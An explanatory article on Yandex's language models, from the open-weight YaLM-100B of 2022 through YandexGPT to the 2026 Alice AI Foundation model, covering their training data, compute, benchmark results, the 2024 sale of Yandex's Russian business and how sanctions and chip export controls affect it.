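# Yandex's language models: YaLM-100B, YandexGPT and Alice AI

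## What is Yandex, and what did it release in YaLM-100B?

Yandex is Russia's largest internet company. It and the state-controlled bank Sber are the country's two main developers of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Arkady Volozh and Ilya Segalovich, friends from school, began writing software to search Russian texts in the early 1990s and launched the Yandex search engine on 23 September 1997. The name is short for "Yet Another iNDEXer". The search engine now has roughly 72% of the Russian market. The company has also added maps, taxis, food delivery and cloud computing. Until July 2024 it belonged to a Dutch holding company, Yandex N.V., which listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2011.

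In October 2017 Yandex launched a voice assistant, Alice, for phones and computers, and a year later it was selling a smart speaker with Alice built in. In a June 2021 post, Yandex described a family of language models called YaLM ("Yet another Language Model"), with up to 13 billion parameters. The models already produced up to 17% of Alice's interactive replies, wrote captions for search results and helped rank the short answers at the top of the results page. Alice also began using a YaLM model to make up stories on request that year, according to Yandex's *yet another conference 2021 turning a new page* (2021). YaLM-100B, which Yandex released for free in June 2022, was the largest of the family.

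YaLM-100B has 100 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Yandex trained YaLM-100B on 300 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Yandex released YaLM-100B as a base model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the parameters and run the model on their own machines.

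### The release, and the claim to be the largest

Yandex released YaLM-100B on 23 June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits research and commercial use. Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*, an entry in an index of open-source software, preserves the model's full README, the file of instructions that accompanies the code. Running the model required about 200 GB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), since each of its 100 billion parameters takes up two bytes. Yandex had tested it on four of Nvidia's A100 chips with 80 GB each, and on eight older V100s with 32 GB each. A company or a university with a computing cluster could meet these requirements, but they were far beyond what a hobbyist could manage.

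Training models like YaLM-100B takes millions of dollars and years of work, so only large companies have them. Yandex said it released the model because research would slow down unless developers shared what they knew, according to Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022). The company also told the press that YaLM-100B had more parameters than any other GPT-like model under an open-source licence that allowed commercial use.

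The claim holds up against the obvious rival, Meta's OPT. One day earlier, Meta had released a 66-billion-parameter model that it described as the largest "unrestricted" open-source model to date, according to Reuters' *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* (2022). "Unrestricted" overstated how open the model was. Meta released every size of OPT under a non-commercial licence, and researchers had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter version, according to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the models. A start-up could build a product on YaLM-100B but not on OPT.

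Yandex's claim to the record needs two qualifications. "GPT-like" normally means a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters, as in OpenAI's GPT-3. Much bigger models already existed in the mixture-of-experts design, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier Meta releases of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Whether those undercut Yandex's claim depends on their licence and on how strictly one reads "GPT-like". The record was also short-lived. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the international BigScience project, has 176 billion parameters, and its model card, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), estimates a release date of 11 July 2022, eighteen days after YaLM-100B. BLOOM's licence also allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of harmful applications, which YaLM-100B's Apache 2.0 licence does not.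 Yandex could therefore still claim the largest dense model with no conditions on what people did with it.

### What went into it

About a quarter of the tokens came from The Pile, an English collection from the research group EleutherAI. Yandex gathered the rest, which was in Russian. Web pages from its own search index made up 49% of the total, news 12%, books 10%, a research corpus named Taiga 3%, social-media dialogues 1.5% and Russian Wikipedia 0.5%. These shares are approximate and add up to 101%. The model was trained on some of these subsets as many as three times.

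The web pages are where owning a search engine helped. Yandex started from about 100 TB of them and kept about 1 TB, using five filters that the README lists:

1. Deduplication. A technique called locality-sensitive hashing gives similar documents the same short code, so that near-copies fall into clusters without anyone having to compare every pair. Yandex kept one text from each cluster.
2. Length. Very short and very long texts went out, along with texts that had too few natural sentences, such as menus and lists of links.
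3. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Boilerplate that repeats itself scores very low and random strings of characters score very high. Yandex discarded both ends.
4. Domain. Whole sites with repetitive text, online shops for instance, were left with no pages in the set.
5. A quality classifier. Yandex collected pages that people had linked to in Russian-language tweets with at least one reply, and trained a small model to tell those pages from random ones. Pages with low scores then went out.

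The fifth filter counts a page as good writing if it resembles the things Russian Twitter users shared and talked about. OpenAI had done something similar with links from Reddit. None of the five filters targets abusive language or personal data. A model that imitates its training text will reproduce some of both, and a base model has had no later training to discourage it.

### Keeping the run stable and fast

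Large training runs of that period often diverged. When a run diverges, the error rises sharply instead of falling slowly over weeks, and the model loses what it had learned. Yandex's developers had this problem repeatedly, and Analytics India Magazine's *Everyone is Open Sourcing their Language Models* summarises what they did about it.

Much of the trouble comes from how computers store numbers. Sixteen-bit formats save memory and time, but the older one, fp16, can't represent numbers above about 65,000. A single larger value overflows, and the error spreads through the next update. The BigScience team had the same problem in early experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model, and *BLOOM* (2022) lists fp16 as the suspected cause. The newer 16-bit format, bf16, divides its bits differently to cover the same range as 32-bit numbers, but with fewer significant digits. Yandex stored its weights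 in bf16. For calculations that needed more precision, it used tf32, a 19-bit format with the same range and more significant digits.

It also added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. One normalisation step came before each block of the network, and another came directly after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The developers also used curriculum learning, in which training starts with easier data and moves on to harder data.

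*BLOOM* reports that adding normalisation after the embeddings made training much more stable but worsened the model's performance on tasks for which it had seen no examples, and that bf16 might have made the normalisation unnecessary. Yandex used both, so if the finding carries over, the normalisation lowered YaLM-100B's quality somewhat and was perhaps not needed.

Speed mattered because a 10% gain saved about a week on an expensive cluster. A single GPU cannot hold a model of this size during training, because the weights, the gradients (the direction in which each weight should move) and the optimiser's running averages for every weight take up well over a terabyte. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, splits all this among the GPUs so that each stores only a slice, but a GPU must then fetch the missing slices from the others whenever it needs a layer. Yandex had the GPUs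 fetch the layers one after another in the background while computation continued, and Analytics India Magazine reports a gain of 80%.

Yandex also made training almost 1.5 times as fast by fusing kernels, which are individual operations on a GPU. For simple operations such as adding two arrays, the GPU spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. A fused kernel combines several operations, so it moves the numbers in and out only once. Switching off dropout increased the speed by another 15%. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network to stop it from memorising a small dataset, and there was little need for it with this much text.

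### How much computing it took

There is a simple rule for estimating training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model: multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. For YaLM-100B:

6 × 100 billion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

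Yandex trained YaLM-100B on 800 A100 chips for about 65 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in bf16, so the cluster could in theory have performed 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The run performed about 13% of that, or 40 trillion operations a second per chip.

That is low. Zhang and colleagues reached 147 trillion per chip on the same hardware and the BigScience team reached 156 trillion, but those are best speeds, while the Yandex figure is an average over two months that presumably included crashes and restarts. BLOOM's whole run is a fairer comparison. By the same rule, its 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens come to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and *BLOOM* gives a total of 1,082,990 hours of computing. If those are GPU hours, as the size of the cluster implies, BigScience used about 32% of the peak. Yandex got less than half as much out of each chip,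 even after all the tuning. Time lost to divergence and the traffic that ZeRO creates between machines probably explain part of the gap. A100s would soon be very hard for a Russian company to buy.

### How good it was

Three months before the release, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that almost everyone was building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The team at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data to find the combination that gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times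 as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| YaLM-100B | 100 billion | 300 billion | 3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

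YaLM-100B was undertrained, though a little less so than its best-known contemporaries. At 20 tokens per parameter, Yandex's 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP could have trained a model of about 39 billion parameters on some 775 billion tokens. The rule predicts that this model would have been better, and it would have needed only about 80 GB to run. It is hard to blame Yandex for missing this, because a 65-day run that ended by 23 June must have started by 19 April, within weeks of the paper's publication. More tokens would also have required looser filters or more passes over the same Russian text. The ratio is meant only to minimize error for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often go far beyond 20 because a small model trained for longer is cheap to serve. Meta, for example, trained the smallest Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

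The README contains no test scores. The best outside measurement comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project that ran 30 models through the same tasks. It summarizes accuracy as a win rate, which is how often a model is more accurate than another on the same task. YaLM-100B's win rate was below 25%, and it was the only large model outside the top ten. Its accuracy also varied more than most models' did with the choice of worked examples in the prompt.

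The researchers suggested that heavy training on Russian might be the reason. The token counts support this, since the tests were in English and only a quarter of the 300 billion training tokens, or 75 billion, were English. Undertraining explains much less, because BLOOM had fewer tokens per parameter and still made the top ten. GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model from Tsinghua University, also made the top ten, so bilingual training does not by itself ruin a model's English. The Stanford tests don't show how well YaLM-100B handled Russian, its main language.

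### What Yandex kept back, and what others did with the rest

Yandex published only some of the "training materials" that Silicon Republic reported it had released with the model. It wrote articles about its methods in English and Russian and posted charts of the run's progress, but the code in the repository is a stock DeepSpeed example with the minimum changes needed to run the finished model. According to the README, it "is not the same code that was used to train the model". The repository also lacks the filtered Russian corpus, so outsiders could use YaLM-100B but could not rebuild it or check how the filters had worked. Meta's licence for OPT was stricter, but Meta was more open about training and released its training code and a logbook of everything that went wrong. Yandex later published its own training tool, YaFSDP, which speeds up training by as much as 26%, according to Yandex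 (2024).

Developers seem to have noticed the release, since Ecosyste.ms counts 3,755 stars and 296 copies for the repository, though starring a repository takes little effort. Outsiders proposed a handful of code changes, but Yandex merged none of them. The repository has ten commits by three people, the last in July 2023. On Hugging Face, where most people look for open models, the *YaLM 100B* page did not identify the software library the model needed or track downloads, so there is no count of how many people ran it. The Stanford evaluation remains the best-documented outside use, and it took eight A100s and about 2,200 GPU hours. Few users could spare that much computing power for a model with weak English and no training in following instructions. Within a year, Yandex itself had moved on to YandexGPT, which it put into Alice.

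## How did YandexGPT become Alice AI, and how good are the models?

Yandex put the first YandexGPT into Alice in May 2023. Users started it by saying "Alice, let's get creative!" and could then ask for a business letter or ideas for a party. Unlike YaLM-100B, the model could follow instructions, and Yandex kept its weights private. Yandex released a new version about every six months until October 2025, when it gave the assistant and its models a common name, Alice AI (*Alice, what's new?*, 2025).

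| Model | Date | Weights | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT | May 2023 | Closed | Yandex's own pretraining |
| YandexGPT 2, 3 and 4 | September 2023 to October 2024 | Closed | Apparently Yandex's own pretraining |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | February 2025 | Closed | Apparently Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | Open, custom licence with a usage cap | Trained from scratch |
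| YandexGPT 5.1 Pro | August 2025 | Closed | Unclear |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | Closed | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Alice AI Search Pretrain | September 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Trained from scratch |
| Alice AI Foundation | September 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Trained from scratch |

### From Yandex's own models to Qwen and back

*T-pro 2.0* (2025), the paper on a competing Russian model, classes YandexGPT as a model pretrained mainly for Russian rather than adapted from a multilingual one. It adds that the early versions did well on Russian benchmarks but trailed the leading multilingual models, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

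Yandex then built Alice AI LLM from Qwen itself, by continuing the pretraining of a finished model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. That model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. Yandex trained it on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian, according to the company's November 2026 technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026). Yandex seems to have built YandexGPT 5 Pro the same way eight months before Alice AI LLM, from a smaller Qwen model.

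The smaller YandexGPT 5 Lite was Yandex's own, but its licence was much more restrictive than YaLM-100B's. The licence allows up to 10 million output tokens a month, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). At 500 tokens an answer, that is 20,000 answers a month, enough for research or a small business but not for a popular product. The two releases of September 2026 went back to Apache 2.0, which has no such cap.

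For most of these models, the only published measure of quality is how often people preferred their answers to another model's. YandexGPT 2 beat the first version 67% of the time, according to prog.world's *YandexGPT 2 is a major update to the Yandex language model*, a repost of Yandex's text. Yandex Cloud's *YandexGPT API* gives the same figure for YandexGPT 5 Pro against its predecessor. Astana Hub reports that in Yandex's internal blind comparisons, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro beat the previous version 58% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 56% of the time. The lead over GPT-4.1 is slim, since two equally good models would each win half the time, and OpenAI had released the newer GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

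### Inside the Foundation model

Foundation's full name is AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base, and it has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Yandex calls it an experiment. The company is using it to test designs for a later "unified reasoning model" meant to let Alice carry out tasks for users, according to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026).

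The model is a mixture of experts. Each of its 48 blocks contains 512 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for every token. The token passes through the ten experts with the highest scores and one more that every token uses. This cuts the arithmetic per token to less than a twentieth of what a dense model of the same size would need, but it doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts. At two bytes per parameter, Foundation takes 160 GB, not much less than YaLM-100B.

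Attention is the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. In full attention, each token can draw directly on every earlier one, so the model has to store more data as the text gets longer. Only 12 of Foundation's 48 attention layers use full attention. The other 36 use Kimi Delta Attention, a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and three of these layers come before each full-attention layer.

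A Kimi Delta layer keeps a table of fixed size instead. For each new token, it looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, compares this with the new value and writes in the difference. Old entries fade at a separate rate for each row. A fixed table must lose some detail, which is presumably why Yandex kept full attention in every fourth layer. In trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the design improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points over the similar method used in Qwen3-Next.

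A preliminary run of the model failed much as YaLM-100B's runs had. The outputs of the experts grew rapidly, and then the error shot up. Smaller models showed no such problem, but a model with fewer layers of the full width did, so Lialikova and colleagues could test remedies cheaply. Changing how the router chose experts did not help. Clipping large values lowered test scores. An extra scaling step worked but slowed training by about 5%. They settled on a penalty for large outputs. If an expert layer produces the numbers xᵢ₁ to xᵢₙ for token i, the penalty starts from

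zᵢ = log(exp(xᵢ₁) + … + exp(xᵢₙ))

and averages the squares over the B tokens in a batch:

L_z = (z₁² + … + z_B²) / B

The software averages this over the layers and adds it to the ordinary prediction error:

L_total = L_main + λ × L_z

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exponentials let the largest output dominate, so zᵢ comes out close to the maximum. For outputs of 1, 2 and 10, zᵢ is 10.0005 and its square about 100. If the 10 grows to 20, the square is 400. Training therefore pushes down the few outputs that are getting out of hand and hardly touches the rest. The run stayed stable, with no loss of speed or of test scores.

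To find out which changes had helped, the team trained four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time. The average test score was 63.0% for the first version, 67.0% with the new training data, 68.6% with the new architecture and 69.1% with new settings such as the learning rate. The new data accounted for almost two thirds of the gain, though adding the changes in a different order might have divided it differently.

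### Missing facts and rewritten pages

The work on data began by comparing a small model that could search the web with a larger one that could not. The small model did far better on short factual questions, so the answers were evidently online. Either the training text lacked them or the models had failed to learn them. Lialikova and colleagues collected the useful pages from the top five search results for each question and looked for them in the training corpus. Only 35% were in the final version; 41% had never been in the raw collection, and filters had removed the other 24%.

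Web filters like those behind YaLM-100B can do harm as well as good. The team doubled the raw collection and trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters to recognise factual pages, because one with 0.5 billion had rejected valuable pages. Running the large classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the team first applied filters that needed less computation and ran the large one on only about 5% of the corpus. The team estimates that this cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant pages.

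A model may still fail to learn a fact that appears in its training data only once or twice, or always in the same words, so Yandex had another model rewrite pages in different styles and settings. For example, one version of a plain sentence about Peter I founding Saint Petersburg in 1703 has a guide telling it to tourists on a riverboat, and another reads like an old chronicle.

The experiment testing this idea trained every model on the same encyclopedia pages, which were known to contain the answers, so only the presentation differed. The model trained on repeated copies of the original pages scored 59.5% on an early Yandex test of facts from Wikipedia. Adding rewrites raised the score to 64.1%, and adding question-and-answer pairs as well raised it to 66.4%.

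The gains did not appear at first at full scale. The team thinks this was because the corpus had grown so much that each useful fact made up a smaller part of it. Yandex then rewrote about 30% of its factual web pages, which added about 3 points on HardMultiQA, a harder test of Russian facts, in a short training run. All the improvements to the corpus together added about 5 points in a longer run.

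Rewriting also helped with a side effect of training on questions and answers generated by a search system. When asked in Russian how long crows' eggs take to hatch, one model gave the answer to a similarly worded question from its training data, that a crow lays 4 to 6 eggs. After the team rewrote the training pairs in more varied ways, the error disappeared on the examples they tried.

### Strong on Russian facts, weaker on English ones

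Lialikova and colleagues ran Foundation and several other base models through the same tests. Each prompt in the factual tests contained five worked examples. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Foundation | Alice AI LLM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 80bn / 3bn | 235bn / 22bn | 284bn / 13bn | 120bn / 12bn |
| HardMultiQA (Russian facts) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
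| WikiWebFacts (Russian facts) | 86.5 | 86.2 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| TriviaQA (English facts) | 79.0 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (English exam questions) | 66.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.1 | 72.6 | 80.7 | 84.8 |

Foundation is good for its size. It scores higher on both tests of Russian facts than DeepSeek's model, which uses more than four times as many active parameters. But Yandex wrote both tests. For HardMultiQA, editors took topics from anonymised requests to Alice and wrote new questions with marking criteria, and other editors then answered the questions independently. This is a sensible way to measure what Alice's users need, but the test favours Yandex because the team also used it to decide which training data worked, which DeepSeek and Nvidia could not do. A lead of 2.5 points is small under those conditions. Yandex has published both tests, so others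 can repeat them.

On TriviaQA, a public test in English, Foundation scores almost 11 points below Nvidia's Nemotron and 5 points below Alice AI LLM, whose English comes from Qwen. A small model can store a limited number of facts, and Yandex seems to have used the space for Russian ones.

All the rivals in the table are base models. The comparison is fair for judging pretraining, but it leaves out the strongest assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have had much more training after that stage.

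### What 96.7% on AIME means

After general pretraining and two short stages that taught Foundation to handle longer texts, Yandex trained it on 280 billion tokens of step-by-step solutions and examples of software agents using tools. After this training, its score on AIME 2026, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 33.3% (10 of 30 problems) to 96.7% (29 of 30).

The score is pass@32, however. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success is

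1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 10% and k at 32, that comes to 97%, even though nine out of ten answers are wrong. For a user who asks once, the relevant score is pass@1, which is usually much lower. Lucky guesses are a minor problem here because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 32 random guesses would include the right one about 3% of the time.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure for a base model because such models often make formatting errors and their answers vary a lot, but later reinforcement learning can make a rare success common. A high pass@32 suggests what that training could bring out. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same number of active parameters and fewer than half as many in total, also scored 96.7%, so the result does not show a lead over competitors.

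In a second, fairer comparison, Lialikova and colleagues gave the models from before and after the reasoning stage the same short course of fine-tuning on worked examples. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, the later model led by 72.6 points in pass@32 before this fine-tuning, but by only 3.8 points in pass@1 after it. The two measures differ, but most of the large jump was probably an ability that a little fine-tuning could also have brought out. The gain was more solid on repairing real software. After the same fine-tuning, the later model completed 54.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 31.0% for the earlier one.

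Good problems for this stage were scarce. To build one collection, Yandex started with about 140 billion web documents and ended with a million mathematics problems. Most had no reliable answer to check against, so a model solved each problem eight times, and Yandex kept the problem only if at least half the answers agreed. This method removes many badly worded problems but doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently.

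### Almost the same computing as in 2022

The rule used for YaLM-100B, 6 × active parameters × tokens, also gives a rough estimate of the newer models' training compute. The token counts for YandexGPT 5 Lite come from PromptLayer's *yandexgpt 5 lite 8b pretrain*.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B (2022) | 100 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
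| YandexGPT 5 Lite (2025) | 8 billion | 15.3 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Foundation (2026) | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ |

Foundation took less than twice as much computing as YaLM-100B, and less than half as much as YandexGPT 5 Lite. This comparison counts only Foundation's final run. The four trial versions trained on a total of 8 trillion tokens, which adds over 40%, and filtering and rewriting the data took further computing.

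These totals are small by international standards. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so by the same rule Qwen3-235B-A22B took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 15 times as much as Foundation. Yandex got the benefit of that training for free when it built Alice AI LLM on top of Alibaba's model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,500 times Foundation's total. The newest frontier models have probably used more.

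YaLM-100B and Foundation have no test in common, so nobody can quantify the progress between them, but it is clearly large. Much of the difference comes from how Yandex used its computing. Each token now passes through 3 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, so Yandex could train on 60 times as many tokens with slightly more computing. The training text is also better chosen, and rewriting it helps the model learn more from it. Foundation was also trained with Muon, an optimiser that earlier research found could match the usual one with about half the computing.

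Some of the ability also came from computing that others had paid for. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) reports Yandex's statement that it built Foundation without third-party foreign components. That is accurate for the weights, which started from random numbers. But Yandex used Alice AI LLM, a descendant of Qwen, to help select the legal texts, and took some of the reasoning examples from public datasets. A model that learns from a stronger model's solutions gets some of the results of that model's training without repeating it.

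### The assistant that people use

Foundation remains a base model for developers and is not used in the Alice chat. Yandex updated the language, search and multimodal models behind the chat in June 2026, according to CNews' *Большое обновление «Алисы AI»* (2026). The short answers at the top of Yandex's search results come from a fine-tuned version of Alice AI Search Pretrain, which has 35 billion parameters, about 600 million of them active. One part of the model reads the documents and picks out the relevant information, and another writes the answer, as CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026) explains. This design suits search, where a model has to process a lot of text and produce a short answer very quickly.

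In September 2026, 59 million people used Alice AI, according to the research company Mediascope (Сергеева, 2026, *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла вдвое*). China's DeepSeek was second in Russia and Sber's GigaChat third. Yandex itself counted 41 million weekly users at the start of that month, five times as many as a year earlier (VerKo, 2026, *«Алиса AI» достигла исторического максимума*). *«Алиса AI» набирает аудиторию* (Козлова, 2026) reports that the search answers reached almost 50 million people.

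These numbers are weak evidence of quality because Yandex can distribute Alice through its search engine, browser and speakers, and OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia. Yandex has reported that its search answers did better than Google's AI Overviews in a comparison, but it was again judging its own product. Better evidence would come from MERA, a public set of tests in Russian, or from an arena where users vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. Such rankings for the current Alice AI are hard to find.

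## What did the 2024 split and sanctions do to Yandex and Russian AI?

At the start of 2022, Yandex was a Russian business with a Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., whose shares were listed on Nasdaq. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that arrangement unworkable within days. Nasdaq halted trading in the parent's shares on 28 February. The halt triggered a clause in $1.25 billion of the company's bonds that let holders demand repayment if trading stopped for more than five days, and Yandex N.V. warned that it could not repay them all.

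In June 2022 the EU imposed sanctions on Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, who had lived in Israel since 2014. It described him as a leading businessperson in a sector that brings the Russian government substantial revenue, and alleged that Yandex's search engine promoted state narratives. Volozh resigned from all his posts at the company. In August 2023 he called the invasion "barbaric", and the EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024. By then Yandex's parent company had agreed to sell its Russian businesses.

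### The sale

On 4 February 2024 Yandex N.V. agreed to sell its Russian business for 475 billion roubles. Russia requires departing foreign owners to sell for at least 50% below the market price. The parent's market value had averaged 918 billion roubles over the previous three months, and the businesses being sold brought in more than 95% of its revenue, according to Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles*. The price was about 52% of that market value, which the war had already pushed down. In November 2021 investors had valued the group at $30 billion, more than five times what the sellers received.

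The buyer was a Russian investment fund called Consortium.First. Interfax's *Yandex managers to get 35% stake in Consortium.First following divestment* gives the shares of its five members:

| Member | Share of the fund |
|---|---|
| Yandex's senior managers | 35% |
| Alexander Chachava, a technology investor | 25% |
| Pavel Prass, head of the financial company Infinitum | 15% |
| A fund owned by the oil company Lukoil | 15% |
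| Alexander Ryazanov, a former deputy head of Gazprom | 10% |

The deal could close only if no buyer was under sanctions and both a government commission and the president approved it, according to Interfax's *Terms for closing Yandex divestment*. The buyers paid the cash part in Chinese yuan outside Russia. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that no other currency suited everyone (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

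The buyers paid partly in cash and partly in Yandex N.V.'s own shares, which they bought from existing holders and returned to the company. Yandex N.V. sold about 72% of the business in May 2024 and the last 28% in July. In total it received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million shares, according to Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*. That left 199 million shares outstanding, so the buyers had returned about 45% of the company's stock. The swap gave shareholders stuck in Russia a way to sell their frozen Nasdaq stock.

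### What each side kept

| | Yandex | Nebius Group, the former Yandex N.V. |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Search, advertising, taxis, shopping, Alice, the Russian cloud | An AI cloud; Toloka (data labelling); Avride (self-driving cars); TripleTen (technology courses) |
| Technology | All rights, including the language models and about 1,000 patents | Use of some technologies until the end of 2024 |
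| Data centres | Those in Russia | One in Mäntsälä, Finland |
| Staff | Nearly everyone | About 1,300 people |

Yandex kept all its language models in the split but lost a route to foreign capital and to chips. The Finnish data centre shows how valuable that access to chips was. In November 2023, a cluster of Nvidia H100s there ranked 16th on the Top500 list of supercomputers, at 46.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second). Yandex's three big machines in Russia, all from 2021, had a combined score of 50.4 petaflops.

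Nebius resumed trading on Nasdaq in October 2024 with Volozh as chief executive. It rents computing power to AI developers. Its largest contracts are with Microsoft, worth up to $19.4 billion (September 2025), and Meta, worth up to $27 billion (March 2026). An earlier Meta contract was worth about $3 billion over five years, according to Nebius (2025). Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius in March 2026.

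Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, almost seven times as much as a year earlier, and its net loss shrank to $37.5 million, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). The company spent $7.3 billion on equipment and other assets in those three months. It plans to spend $27 billion in 2026 and $40–45 billion in 2027, much of it from customers' prepayments. Customers have signed contracts for another $38.7 billion of work. Construction delays have pushed some capacity, including later stages of a New Jersey site, into 2027, and the company now expects 2026 revenue at the bottom of its $3.0–3.4 billion range.

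### Who owns Yandex now, and who has sanctioned it

No member of the 2024 consortium had a controlling stake, and the managers' stake was the largest. T-Technologies, the parent of T-Bank, has since become a co-owner, CNews reports. Alexander Kalin, a former head of a brokerage, acquired 6.8% in the summer of 2025 and later sold the company that holds the stake. Olga Bulantseva and Andrei Mordavchenkov now own 26% each of that company and have an agreement on how to run it, according to CNews.

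The Russian state can decide who owns Yandex without owning the company, so shareholdings don't fully show who controls it. Since 2019, a Russian foundation had been able to block large share purchases and the transfer of important technology abroad, and the 2024 deal needed the president's approval.

Yandex's position under sanctions differs by jurisdiction:

- **EU:** The company is not under an asset freeze, but Chachava is. On 16 November 2026 the EU added 12 people and 101 organisations to its list, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026). Chachava left Yandex's board, and the company said that the personal sanctions did not extend to it or its subsidiaries, CNews reports. EU freezes reach companies that a listed person controls or owns more than half of, and Chachava's quarter of the consortium was well short of that.
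- **United States and Britain:** Neither is known to have frozen Yandex's assets, and neither ever sanctioned Volozh. Both put Lukoil under full sanctions in October 2025.
- **Ukraine:** The government imposed sanctions on Yandex and ordered internet providers to block its services in May 2017.

When the EU put Chachava on its sanctions list, it cited a stake in Yandex, a company it said brings the Russian government significant revenue. That reason matters more to Yandex than the listing itself, because it would apply just as well to the other owners or to the company.

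### How Russia gets its chips

Yandex can't legally buy advanced chips, even where the company isn't under sanctions, because export controls cover all of Russia. On the day of the invasion, the United States began requiring licences to send chips and computers to Russia, and its policy was to refuse most applications. The rule also covers goods made elsewhere with American software or equipment, which include practically every advanced chip. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar controls.

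Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. The US government later told the company that it would need a licence to export the A100 and its successor, the H100, to Russia and China, and in October Nvidia closed its Russian office. Russia has no domestic substitute. Its chip designers had relied on factories in Taiwan, which stopped serving them in 2022, and its own plants are about two decades behind.

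Chips still reach Russia through countries that have not joined the sanctions. In October 2024, Bloomberg used trade records to document the best-known case. Between April and August that year, Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia for about $300 million. Most had come to India from Malaysia. The trade broke no Indian law. The buyers on record were Russian trading companies, so the servers' final users are unknown.

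Each server holds eight accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipment could have contained almost 8,900 of them. Yandex's three supercomputers together have 3,776 A100s. If the servers were full of H100s, one trader delivered over seven times the supercomputers' combined AI computing power in five months.

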